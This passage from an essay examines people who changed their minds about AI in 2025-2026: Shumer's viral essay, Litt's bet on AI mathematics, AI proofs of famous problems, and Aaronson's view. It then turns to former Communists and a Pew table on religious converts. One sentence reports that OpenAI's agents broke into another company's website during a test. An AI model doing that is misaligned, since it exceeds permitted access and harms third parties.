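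METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains. METR also examined seven people who had claimed a tenfold increase in value on at least two questions. It could see public work by two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. The sample is weak because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

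The slowdown METR measured in 2025 is now out of date, because it involved models that Karpathy would say basically didn't work as agents. It is still uncertain how much faster today's models make a skilled developer, because METR's later studies couldn't measure this well. People are also no better at noticing how long things take than they were with the older models.

### "Something Big Is Happening"

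On February 10, 2026, Matt Shumer posted an essay on X that reached far more people than all the programmers' posts combined. Shumer runs OthersideAI, which makes the AI writing tool HyperWrite. *Fortune* published a shorter version the next day as *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026).

Shumer's essay begins, "Think back to February 2020." He recalls that a few people were talking about a virus overseas, anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed odd, and three weeks later the world had changed. He thinks AI is now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID. He says he has been giving his friends and family "the polite, cocktail-party version", because the honest version makes him sound as if he has lost his mind.

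Shumer writes that he tells an AI what app he wants, leaves the computer for four hours and returns to find the app finished, better than he would have made it and "with no corrections needed". By his account, the AI opens the app, clicks the buttons and changes whatever it doesn't like. When he tests the result, "it's usually perfect". He says his Monday went this way, and predicts that lawyers, accountants and everyone else who works at a screen will have the same experience within one to five years, or sooner.

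The longer original is more exact about the turning point. According to Velikov, in *Something Big Is Happening*, Shumer dated it to February 5, when OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models. He published on February 10, so he had at most five days with the models he said had made him unnecessary.

Most of the rest of the essay is advice. Shumer tells readers to pay $20 a month for Claude or ChatGPT, choose the best model in the settings, and give it real work instead of quick questions. He says they can follow him on X to find out which model is best. He also recommends that they spend an hour a day experimenting, save money, avoid new debt, and reconsider what they tell their children about good grades and stable professions.

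QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) reports that the essay had 73 million views by Thursday morning, according to X's "not-always-reliable metrics". A week later, Advisor Perspectives (2026) put the count at more than 80 million. Even an accurate count wouldn't show how many people had read all 5,000 words. But the essay clearly provoked a strong reaction, and it came out while investors were selling off shares in software companies that AI might replace.

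### A convert's story without the doubt

Shumer never says that he used to be a skeptic, and such a claim would have been hard to believe. He had spent six years building an AI company, and he writes that he has "always been early to adopt AI tools". The few months before the essay shocked him, but they strengthened a belief in AI that he already held.

Shumer confesses to having held back. Nahman, in *The "world" according to AI pushers*, aptly hears "a whistle-blower's tone" in this. A whistle-blower is credible because they belong to the organization, whereas a former skeptic is credible because they once didn't believe. Admitting that he had given his friends a polite version also explains why they hadn't heard any of this before, and suggests that telling them now takes some courage.

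Shumer does practice a kind of stake inoculation. Early on he says that although he works in AI, he has "almost no influence over what's about to happen", because a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies decide it. Few readers would have suspected him of having that influence. They were more likely to wonder whether he would make money if they believed him.

Shumer's essay is a conversion story in which the reader is the skeptic. He tells readers who tried ChatGPT in 2023 and weren't impressed that "you were right", because those models really did make things up. They can then change their minds without admitting they were foolish. For the next steps, he suggests a paid subscription, which provides the encounter with AI, and an hour a day with it, which becomes the new duty. At the end he asks readers to share the essay with someone who needs it.

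This is cleverer than telling doubters to question themselves, as Klein does, and it answers a common objection on its merits. Shumer then spoils it by writing that anyone who still thinks AI has hit a wall hasn't used the current models, has a motive for playing them down, or is going by what they saw in 2024. That leaves out someone like Luu, who uses the new models all the time and still finds them doing things that would get a person fired.

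### The replies

In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón objects that COVID didn't need a 5,000-word essay to convince anyone it was real, whereas AI has to get through regulation, purchasing departments and liability rules before it changes much. Those obstacles are a good reason to expect slower change. But many people did need convincing about COVID in February 2020, which was Shumer's point. Shumer's comparison is flawed because he chose a warning that came true. People also prepared for disaster from the year-2000 computer bug, and it didn't happen.

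Pavón also complains that nearly all the evidence is personal. Shumer doesn't name the app he built that Monday or show its code or his prompts, whereas Varda and Woolf published all of these for theirs. Marcus makes the same objection in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*. He adds that Shumer's original essay cited METR's measurements of how long a task AI can do without mentioning that METR counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. The essay also left out METR's trial in which developers wrongly believed AI had sped them up. Marcus does concede that something had changed, and quotes a skilled programmer friend who could now describe a program, let the AI work and "sometimes!" get the right answer, where Shumer had said "usually".

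Chilson and Frazier (2026) replied to Shumer in *Fortune*, under a headline that credited him only with noticing something big. Both have positions at the Abundance Institute. They agree that AI can do long, complex tasks at record speed, but they dislike the gloom. They think AI could be "the greatest democratizing event of all time", and tell of a father who used Google's Gemini to find care for his dying son. They also wrongly accuse Shumer of contradicting himself because he says a few people control AI's future but builds whole apps from a few sentences, as anyone could. Being able to use a product doesn't let people decide what its makers will build next.

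Their stronger point is that Shumer must have known his essay would scare readers, because it opens with a pandemic that killed millions. Shumer said afterwards that he hadn't meant to scare people. They worry that frightened voters will make legislators restrict AI, and would rather he had promoted laws protecting people's right to use it. They offer no evidence about how well the apps worked, which is what readers most need to know.

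Many critics objected that Shumer had a financial interest in AI. Tim Rice of the *Daily Wire*, quoted in Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning*, wrote, "Guy who sells AI tools warns us AI is coming for every job," and added that Shumer then tells us to pay for tools like his. But the essay recommends Claude and ChatGPT, and an app company gains little by announcing that anybody can now make an app in an hour. Shumer's gains are less direct. According to rajat, he has an investment fund for AI infrastructure and developer tools and is listed with an agency that books paid speakers. TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026) names two of the companies he backs, Etched and AgentRelay. Given these interests and his enthusiasm for AI, his endorsement should barely change anyone's mind, though he may well believe every word.

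Shumer's record is a more serious problem. In September 2024 he released a model called Reflection 70B and claimed state-of-the-art results that independent researchers couldn't reproduce. Some accused him of fraud. In the essay he again asks readers to trust his account of how well AI works, but this time he gives them nothing to test.

Shumer also had AI help him write the essay, which he took as proof of his point, according to Briefly's *Author of viral 'Something Big is Coming' essay says AI helped him write it*. The columnist Megan McArdle agreed that if machine-written "word salad" could persuade so many people, they should expect AI to be very disruptive. The essay's success is decent evidence that AI can help write persuasively, but not that the essay is true or that AI can do the work of Shumer's father, a lawyer near retirement for whom he says he wrote it. In the same interview,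 Shumer said people deserved a warning "even if there is a 20% chance of this happening". That argument is sensible, and much more modest than the essay's claim that "we're not making predictions".

### Ten months later

Shumer was right that something had changed in programming, and about the direction of the change. Even Marcus granted that something had changed, and Hotz, who is far harder to impress with a small app, now says that models are better than he is at some of his own work.

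The claims of near perfection have held up less well. Shumer wrote that if AI "even kind of works" on a task today, you can be almost certain it will do the task nearly perfectly in six months. Nine months later, Hotz gave leading models a first-week assignment, and all but one failed at least one test. The technical workers in METR's survey, many of whom were using the same tools as Shumer in the same months, typically thought their work had become at most twice as valuable. If AI had made them unnecessary for the technical part of their jobs, they would presumably have reported a larger increase.

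It is too early to judge Shumer's predictions about other professions. His "one to five years" runs until 2031, and a fall in software shares reflects investors' fears rather than actual losses among lawyers.

The advice to practice for an hour a day was good whether or not the forecast is right. People who follow it will learn what the tools can make. They will need to time their work, and do some tasks without AI, to learn how much time they are saving.

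In November Hotz was walking around Istanbul, thinking that nobody in the streets knew what was about to happen, much as Shumer had thought in February. Hotz added that he couldn't say he knew either.

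## Daniel Litt's bet and the mathematicians of 2026

George Hotz and the other programmers never said how likely they thought they were to be wrong before they changed their minds. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had bet money on his doubts about AI, at stated odds and with a deadline.

On March 9, 2025, Litt made fun of predictions that AI would soon do everybody's job. "When you want to smell a flower it'll smell for you," he wrote online, in a thread quoted in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. Tamay Besiroglu, a cofounder of the AI company Mechanize, proposed a bet in reply. Litt would pay $750 if, by March 2030, AI could write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, was publishing in 2025. Otherwise Besiroglu would pay $250.

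Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, gave the other terms on Manifold, a site where people bet on predictions. The AI had to do new research without detailed mathematical guidance, with a computing budget of $100,000 per paper, and Litt would judge the result. When someone asked whether a single paper would be enough, Besiroglu posted ChatGPT's reading of the terms. Litt then said he thought the AI should be able to do it repeatedly, but that it would be enough if the AI proved something like the Riemann hypothesis by itself. He intended to let Besiroglu win if the situation was unclear.

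Litt stood to lose $750 if AI succeeded and win $250 if it didn't, so he would break even on average if AI had a 25% chance of success. Presumably Litt thought the chance was lower than that and Besiroglu thought it was higher.

### Why he doubted and why he conceded

Litt expected AI to do high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades, and Besiroglu expected it sooner. Litt was cautious because the models already had far more mathematical knowledge than any person but weren't doing the excellent research that a human with that knowledge would have done. He concluded that they lacked some other abilities and would take a while to gain them.

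In a February 2026 essay, Litt wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet." Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* traces the essay to the results of First Proof, a set of ten research problems. AI had at least partly solved as many as eight of them. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) introduced him as someone "generally seen as a skeptic pushing back at hype". Litt thought he had underrated even existing models, though he said this was "more apparent in the mood of my comments than their content".

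On August 1, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten problems on which nobody had made real progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reported that each solution cost less than $2,000, a fiftieth of what the bet allowed, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. Litt conceded within days. He told Be Giant that AI still hadn't done what the bet required, but that he expected it to very soon.

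Litt explained that the abilities the models lacked were easier for them to acquire than he had expected. The models didn't need some of these abilities because they were so far ahead of people in other ways. He had also assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but he now thought that was "definitely not true". The models' best work was still "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do".

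### What the odds and the deadline add

About two days after his joke about the flower, Litt gave odds that put the chance much higher than the near-zero figure readers would have guessed from the joke alone. This fits his own remark about mood and content. Because he gave odds at the time, readers can tell how skeptical he was without relying on his memory of what he used to think. Uri Geller's biographer claimed only "considerable skepticism", so readers can't tell how much he had.

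Losing the bet also doesn't prove that Litt judged the evidence badly, because things with a 25% chance happen one time in four. His timing is harder to defend. If he had spread a 25% chance evenly over the five years, he would have given about 8% to the first twenty months, which ended with AI proving the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

Litt conceded three and a half years before the deadline rather than waiting for events to decide who was right. He was also the judge of his own bet, which would have been a serious problem if he had ruled in his own favor. Instead, he gave up money he could have kept until 2030 and said publicly that he had been too slow to see what was happening. Traders on Besiroglu's market seem to have been less sure than Litt that Besiroglu would win. In April, two months after Litt said he expected to lose, they still put Besiroglu's chances at only 63%.

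The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in number theory, nearly settled the bet anyway. Litt had named the problem in advance. The bet required AI to work alone, so a strict judge could object that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had worked on the proof with the company's Claude models. But Litt had promised to favor Besiroglu in unclear cases.

Litt did change his mind about how fast AI would progress, going from thinking the event unlikely to expecting it soon. But he never thought mathematics was beyond machines, so his view changed less than Hofstadter's.

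Litt still says that the claims people made for AI in early 2025 were "dramatically overhyped at the time", even though many have since come true. A day after his interview appeared, he published *The End of Mathematics* (Litt 2026), a talk he had given at a meeting at OpenAI. Everyone there took it as a premise that AI would become far better than people at mathematics, and Litt described how progress in the field might still stall. Three groups, two of them using AI, had just found very similar proofs of the same conjecture at almost the same time. Colleagues had told him they no longer discussed unfinished work, because a model could complete it from a few key ideas. He argued that if universities keep rewarding people for proving theorems, mathematicians will do best by having AI pick conjectures and solve them, and nobody will read the papers.

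Litt called this a story, not a prediction. He told Scientific American that in five years he expects to be doing the best work of his life with these tools.

### Thirty-two of the top hundred

In mid-2025, the big news was that AI had matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, measures the progress made by December 2026. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

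The ranking measures fame, which isn't the same as importance. But many people had tried and failed to solve the famous problems near the top of djbinder's list, which answers one of the doubters' better arguments. A trader on Besiroglu's market had dismissed earlier AI results as solutions to problems that nobody had looked at. djbinder also found no sign that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of those by humans over the past decade.

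The largest batch came on October 6, when OpenAI released papers on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 63% of the papers give full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. 42% have a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so its model fully solved around 6% of them, which is a large number of open problems but a small share of those it tried.

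Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses over the next few days. Tim Santens had thought that one of the results, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found his favorite trick in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative" and wrote, "I am stunned." His example complicates the argument about whether AI has ideas of its own, because the trick was his but he hadn't thought of using it on those problems.

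The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, was proved on November 20. That summer, Scientific American had reported that Claude's advance on a related question brought the hypothesis no closer to being solved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library have verified the proof. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

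### Scott Aaronson and the skeptics of 2006

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, made his statement between the first and last of these results. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls what he and his colleagues used to say twenty years ago about AI taking over the world. They said that we would first see warning signs, with AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and AI solving major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Millennium Problems, which carry million-dollar prizes. "Wake me up when *that* happens!" they would say.

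By September 2026 both had happened. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's website during a test, and a week before Aaronson's post OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Problems. The problem is whether solutions to the equations for fluid flow can start smooth and later break down, and they can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. People and AI both made crucial contributions, and the credit was disputed. OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing, and Aaronson doubted that anyone had yet read and understood all 166 pages of the solution.

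Aaronson describes his view as the skeptical position of 2006, updated for the evidence, and writes it out as three lines of capital A's. The singularity is the point at which accelerating technology, especially AI, changes human life fundamentally and almost at once. Aaronson thinks it has begun, but very unevenly, and gives the example that he still unloads the dishwasher. As a test, he asks whether he would have agreed twenty years ago, if shown the news of the past few weeks, that it looked like the beginning of a singularity. He says he would have, and that he can't take that answer back now.

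Unlike most converts, who say they used to be skeptics, Aaronson claims that he still is one and that only the evidence has changed. This makes the people who aren't alarmed look like the ones who have abandoned skepticism. The argument is effective, and he has some right to make it because his earlier doubts are on record. Huxiu's *斯科特·阿伦森：从否认AI奇点到宣称“奇点已开始”* (2026), a Chinese profile of him, recounts a 2009 debate with Yudkowsky in which Aaronson said that superhuman AI might be a thousand years away, or several thousand, and repeated it when Yudkowsky was incredulous.

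The test compares 2006 with 2026, but his mind changed in several steps between those years. He worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, and in 2023 he wrote a post about having been wrong. In September 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, he said AI could help a researcher get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper.

Aaronson is tired of people who say that nobody ever denied AI could do its latest feat, and that they will reconsider when it does the next one. The test is useful because asking what they would have said beforehand makes that harder. But he is reporting the skeptics' conditions from memory, and not every skeptic had the same ones. The economist Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, reprinted his skeptical 2005 review of a book on the singularity. He thinks the most important part today is its argument about how demand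 responds as computing gets cheaper. A proof about fluids doesn't address that argument, and Quiggin remains unconvinced. In his subtitle, he describes superhuman AI as twenty years away "like fusion power", which was already out of date for mathematics when he posted it in October.

A bigger problem is that people can be wrong beforehand about what an achievement would mean. If someone had told Hofstadter in 1979 about Deep Blue's victory at chess, he would have concluded that general intelligence had arrived, and if he couldn't take that back, he would have been stuck with a mistake. People learned from Deep Blue that chess needs less general intelligence than they had thought, but Aaronson's test would stop them from using that lesson.

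It seems fairer to accept any reason a doubter gave before the news came. Litt meets that standard because he had told the research group Epoch AI that AI's mathematical abilities could stay jagged for a long time, very strong on some problems and weak on others. His claim now that the models do only a sliver of mathematics is therefore not a new excuse. Aaronson's own list also does better than Hofstadter's chess prediction, because it had more than one item and another Millennium Problem was solved two months after he wrote it.

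Aaronson agrees that predictions of AI doom sound like an apocalyptic religion. But he says nobody is asking for faith anymore, only for people to believe "the front-page news". He compares this to a deal that lets him wait until Jesus has returned before accepting him. This is a good answer to deBoer and Heaven about the theorems and the hacking. But the same passage also refers to a "coming machine god", which has not been in the news, and a reader still has to extrapolate from Navier–Stokes to believe in it.

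### Proofs that nobody understands

The mathematician Benjamin Collas (2026) resists the conclusion without disputing any of the proofs. In an essay from August, he argues that mathematics exists to serve human understanding and is "not a stock of results". He takes this idea from the 1982 Fields medalist William Thurston, who thought that measuring progress in theorems was a bit like printing the first 10,000 primes and calling it mathematics.

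In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes what he considers his second-best theorem. Its proof is only a few pages long once the preliminaries are in place. He says the preliminaries are even easier, because they mostly repeat a dozen or so classic papers with slightly more general axioms. Presumably the achievement was seeing that those axioms were worth having, which counting theorems would not measure.

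The experience of Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, supports Collas. She had spent years working toward a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems even slightly better approximate answers are out of reach. OpenAI's release in October included a proof. In texts she sent Aaronson that night, which he quotes (Aaronson, 2026), she called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help" and its central construction "some alien craziness". The theorem had a Lean certificate, but Moshkovitz, one of the people best able to understand it, couldn't yet say why it was true.

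Collas's argument is about what mathematics is for, so it doesn't help much against the converts' main claim, which is about what machines can do. Aaronson even shares Collas's premise. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wants to keep human understanding at the center of mathematics, and says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects uses to follow once people understand the ideas. AI may be able to help with that understanding too. When Moshkovitz couldn't find a clear statement of one step, she asked Astra, which put it together from claims scattered across the paper.

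By late November Aaronson had little appetite for arguing about it. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says he doesn't even like alcohol much, and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had released separate proofs of another famous conjecture in his field on the same day.

### From mathematics to everything else

Some people on Besiroglu's market thought that if he won, the consequences would extend far beyond mathematics. One commenter reasoned that the *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, so at $100,000 each, AI could match its yearly output for $4 million. For $400 million it could produce a hundred times as much, which the commenter thought would be worth more than a year of all human mathematics. The commenter argued that a company that could do this would spend at least as much on having AI design better AI, and a singularity would be under way.

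The commenter's prices were, if anything, too high. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing for each of the October results. OpenAI tried about eleven problems for every one it published a result on, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, each published result cost more like $1,000 to $11,000. Most of those results may be below *Annals* level, but the gap between these costs and the commenter's prices is wide. The step from proving theorems to designing AI is the doubtful one.

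Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks that step will be easy. He argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. The claim about testable tasks is convincing, and it fits what Hotz saw happen with code. But a new way of training AI is harder to test than a proof, which a program can check. Testing it takes expensive experiments and someone to judge whether the improvement will last.

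Much other work is even harder to test. The blogger backofmind, in *it's in the literature*, doubts that AI's success in mathematics will transfer well to other sciences, and expects it to transfer even less to the humanities and not at all to management. People are already testing the claim about management. Wiblin describes a real café and a real shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and says the models still struggle with complex tasks in the real world. He lists the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

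Litt's mistake about the *Annals* is a reason for caution. He knew the subject well but wrongly assumed that an AI that could write one great paper could write them all. If AI's skill is uneven even within mathematics, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weak evidence that AI can run a café.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast it will get there and how much it will change. The proofs strongly support the claims about direction. They also bear on speed, because a week before the Riemann hypothesis was settled, the forecasts of people who followed the subject closely were about nine years too late. That error should make anyone less sure that AI will take a long time to do other kinds of work, but it doesn't show that AI will do them soon.

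## Former Communists and the charge that converts go too far

After Daniel Litt conceded his bet, he still doubted that AI could do most of what mathematicians do. Other people adopt the opposite belief when they discover a big mistake, and critics often suspect them of going too far. Writers who had abandoned Communism faced this charge around 1950, when several published accounts of why they had believed in it and why they stopped.

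The best known of these books is *The God That Failed* (1949), a collection of essays by six writers. Its editor, the British politician Richard Crossman, wanted to describe "the journey into Communism, and the return". A Tablet essay on the book's history, also titled *The God That Failed*, notes that Crossman wrote of "converts" and that the British edition was subtitled "a confession". Arthur Koestler, Ignazio Silone and Richard Wright had been active party members. Crossman called the other three, André Gide, Louis Fischer and Stephen Spender, "Worshipers From Afar".

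### Arthur Koestler's two conversions

Koestler, a journalist born in Budapest, joined the Communist Party at the end of 1931. He writes that he was "ripe for it" and that the society around him was falling apart and thirsting for faith. Reading Marx, Engels and Lenin affected him like "a mental explosion". *The God that Flickered* (RealClearBooks, 2020) quotes his description of light pouring in from all directions and the universe falling into place like a jigsaw puzzle. He felt that every question had an answer and that his doubts belonged to a past spent among "those who don't know". He writes that the convert's only remaining worry was that he might lose his faith again.

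In Paris from 1933, Koestler worked for Willi Münzenberg, a propagandist who founded relief organizations as a cover for political campaigns. Koestler called the method "charity as a vehicle for political action" (quoted in Modern Age, 2016). In 1937, Franco's side arrested him in Spain, where he was reporting on the civil war. In prison, expecting execution, he came to feel that charity was "one of the gravitational forces" that hold civilization together. Columbia Magazine calls this insight banal, but it can't have seemed so to someone who had spent years helping to use charity as a cover. The insight destroyed his faith in Soviet virtue, and he resigned from the party in 1938.

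Koestler tells the second story much as he told the first. In both, something shakes a man whose world is already in trouble, he sees everything differently, and he takes up a cause. Koestler uses religious language for both, and in his autobiography he says "a new faith" saved him from drowning when he left the party. He also still divided people into those who know and those who don't. In *The Ex-Communist's Conscience* (1950), the Marxist historian Isaac Deutscher quotes him telling British and American anti-Communists that former Communists were "the only people on your side who know what it's all about".

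He did claim to know far less about the universe under his new faith than under the old one. In his youth, he says, the universe was an open book, written in the language of physics and social forces. Later it seemed to be written in invisible ink, and people could make out only a small part of it in "rare moments of grace".

Koestler published these accounts a decade or more after he left. *Moving away from Communism*, a scholarly chapter about him, warns that people smooth their memories into a logical story. It still treats his account of his feelings as reliable, arguing that nobody could write 1,100 pages of autobiography without a strong memory and probably some diaries. It also checks some of his facts against biographies, but biographers can confirm events such as an arrest more easily than feelings. Koestler said he had failed to recapture how the party felt to him at the time because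 "irony, anger, and shame kept intruding". The two conversions may therefore look alike partly because he was already disillusioned when he described them.

Koestler compares his years as a Communist to the biblical story of Jacob, who worked seven years to marry Rachel and woke up next to her sister Leah. Koestler says that he too had served for seven years before he found out he had "slept with an illusion", though by his own dates it was a little over six.

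### Inside knowledge and the cost of leaving

Readers took these writers seriously because they had seen Communism from the inside. In his novel *Darkness at Noon*, Koestler tried to explain why leading Bolsheviks at Stalin's show trials confessed to crimes they hadn't committed. His hero confesses as a last service to the party. Time's *Out of the Labyrinth* reports that an account by Walter Krivitsky, a defector from Soviet military intelligence, matched Koestler's guess. But in 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev attributed the false confessions of those years to torture, a simpler explanation. Koestler had noticed a motive that outsiders would probably have missed, and may have given it too much weight.

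In the 1930s Whittaker Chambers built a spy ring of American journalists and government officials for Soviet military intelligence. When he left in 1938, he knew that staying could mean death for him and his family, according to the Bill of Rights Institute's *The Unshakable Witness*. He then spent ten fairly quiet years, mostly at *Time* magazine. In 1948 he accused Alger Hiss, a former State Department official, of having belonged to the Communist underground. Hiss denied it, and a jury convicted him of perjury. The novelist Lionel Trilling wrote in The New York Review of Books that Chambers "was as much on trial as Alger Hiss" and perhaps suffered more.

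Less prominent people also suffered for leaving. Time's *The Revolt of the Intellectuals* describes the critic Malcolm Cowley as wanting only to recover in peace, while furious Communists, "old hands at character assassination", had no intention of letting him.

As with Mark Lynas's lost friends, these losses are a reason to think the writers were sincere. But leaving also brought rewards. Gide's 1936 book about his trip to the Soviet Union sold 146,000 copies within a year. Dublin Review of Books' *Righteous Renegade* says that the warmest reviews came from the political right, which made him uncomfortable, while his friends on the left were hostile or had reservations. *The God That Failed* sold hundreds of thousands of copies in its first decade, and a CIA-funded organization handed out additional copies.

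The most useful evidence in such books doesn't depend on what the author gave up. Gide kept seeing the same welcome banners on his tour and at first assumed that Moscow had told each local branch how to greet him. Then he found out that the banners were traveling with him in the baggage van.

### Deutscher's inverted Stalinist

Deutscher reviewed *The God That Failed* in 1950. The Polish party had expelled him in 1932, but he remained a Marxist, so he too had a stake in how people told the story of leaving the party. He agreed that former Communists had every right to expose Stalin's rule and revolt against it, but he denied that they understood it better than anyone else. Most of them, he said, had worked on the party's literary fringe and were still too upset to think clearly.

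Deutscher then describes how a typical break develops. Nearly everyone starts as what he calls a heretic, leaving the party in the name of communism and hoping to save its ideals from Moscow's bureaucrats. They want to throw out the dirty water and keep the baby. Later they decide that "the baby is a monster" and become renegades, who give up socialism altogether and often end up defending the capitalism they used to attack.

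Deutscher's main objection is that the renegade still thinks like a Stalinist. Deutscher calls him "an inverted Stalinist" who "continues to see the world in white and black", with the colors switched. The Communist who saw no difference between fascists and moderate socialists now sees none between Nazism and Communism, and he thinks himself infallible, as he once thought the party was.

Deutscher also worried about the political effects. He compares the former Communists to Wordsworth and Coleridge, who welcomed the French Revolution and then became obsessed with the danger of its ideas. Coleridge even denounced a bill against cruelty to animals as a kind of Jacobinism, the politics of the revolution's radical party. Deutscher argues that the fear such men spread delayed parliamentary reform and helped the slave trade survive.

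Louis Fischer lends this portrait some support in the collection, where he wrote that some people were "authoritarian by inner compulsion" and fought Communism with Communist-like violence and intolerance. But Fischer and Silone, two of the six authors, fit the portrait badly. Silone still called the Italy he had rebelled against "pseudo-democratic", and Fischer rejected both communism and capitalism. Deutscher makes an exception of Silone on some points, but dismisses Fischer's position as "a feeble face-saving formula". If he also treats authors who embrace capitalism as renegades, it is hard to see how anyone could have left the party and satisfied him.

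His answer to that was to stay out of both camps and watch events from a "watch-tower". This would suit a historian better than a former spy who knows the names of other spies.

### Former Communists and ex-Communists

In "The Ex-Communists" (1953), the political theorist Hannah Arendt separated people whom Deutscher had mostly lumped together. According to a later essay in Commonweal, which first published hers, Arendt's *former* Communists start new lives after leaving the party, and their years in it become just a fact in their biography. Her *ex-Communists* keep Communism at the center of their lives and make a public role out of having broken with it.

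Arendt took the distinction from Chambers's autobiography, *Witness* (1952). Chambers proudly called himself an ex-Communist, meaning someone who knew why he joined, served with devotion, broke unconditionally and knew why he broke. He writes in *Witness* that "two faiths were on trial" in the Hiss case. He also predicted that the final conflict would be between the Communists and the ex-Communists. According to Deutscher, Silone had once jokingly told the leader of the Italian Communists the same thing.

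Arendt thought Chambers still reasoned as he had in the party. In her view, he saw history as a battle between two sides, considered anyone who seemed to be on neither confused or cowardly, and believed that he personally was helping to decide the outcome. Ex-Communists, for example, called liberals too stupid or timid to see that their own principles led to Communism, much as Communists had called them unwitting helpers of capitalism. Above all, she objected to informing. Ex-Communists argued that only informers could defeat a society of informers, but she thought relying on them would bring police methods into ordinary life.

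Arendt's husband, Heinrich Blücher, who had fought in Berlin with the Marxist Spartacus League, read *Witness* before she did. He told her that Chambers's allegations were undoubtedly correct and that Chambers had no choice but to inform. She disagreed about the informing. A reader can agree with Arendt about how a witness should behave and still believe what the witness says.

Her distinction also exposes a weakness in Deutscher's generalizations. Former Communists who moved on didn't usually write memoirs or testify to Congress, so the public heard mostly from those who hadn't moved on. Deutscher mentions in passing that a few quietly held to their objections, but there may have been far more, and he would have had little reason to hear of them.

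### They were largely right about Stalin

Stalin's government killed and imprisoned enormous numbers of innocent people, and the show trials were frauds. Koestler went from serving that government to denouncing it, an almost complete reversal, and his later view of it was right. In *The Strangled Cry*, Strachey (1961) writes of the literature of anti-Communism that whether it is good or bad to react against something depends on what the thing is.

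Overcorrection means changing a belief further than the new evidence warrants, so judging it requires looking at the evidence as well as the size of the change. Deutscher accepted the evidence about Stalin but disagreed with the renegades about whether to blame Stalin or communism itself. Blaming communism isn't automatically an overcorrection, and the famine in Mao's China and the killings in Cambodia later gave people more reason to do so.

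But being right about Stalin didn't make these writers right about everything else. Chambers knew a great deal about Soviet spies. American Diplomacy's *Whittaker Chambers* (2001) describes how he also came to see the Cold War as a conflict between faith in man and faith in God, which his years as a spy hardly qualified him to judge. He also believed that he was leaving the winning side for the losing one, but the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

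Some of the writers could have seen the truth sooner. Fischer reported from Russia for 17 years, mostly favorably, and broke with the Soviet cause only when Stalin made his pact with Hitler in 1939. He called this his "Kronstadt", after the sailors' revolt that the Red Army crushed in 1921. The anarchists Emma Goldman and Alexander Berkman had given up on the Bolsheviks over the crushing of that revolt, 18 years before Fischer did.

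### Are converts more zealous?

Deutscher and Arendt relied on a handful of prominent people. Surveys of religious converts cover many more, though they measure devotion rather than black-and-white thinking. In 2009, Pew Research Center's *The “Zeal of the Convert”* used data from a large 2007 survey to compare Americans who had joined their present religion from another one, or from none, with those who still belonged to their childhood religion.

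| | Converts | Nonconverts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important to them | 69% | 62% | 7 |
| Attend services at least weekly | 51% | 44% | 7 |
| Believe in God with absolute certainty | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Pray every day | 70% | 62% | 8 |
| Share their views on God at least weekly | 29% | 20% | 9 |
| Think theirs is the one true faith | 27% | 22% | 5 |

Converts scored slightly higher than lifelong members on every measure, but nearly three-quarters of converts did not think theirs was the one true faith. Among Mormons, though, lifelong members were more likely than converts to attend services regularly and to think theirs was the one true faith.

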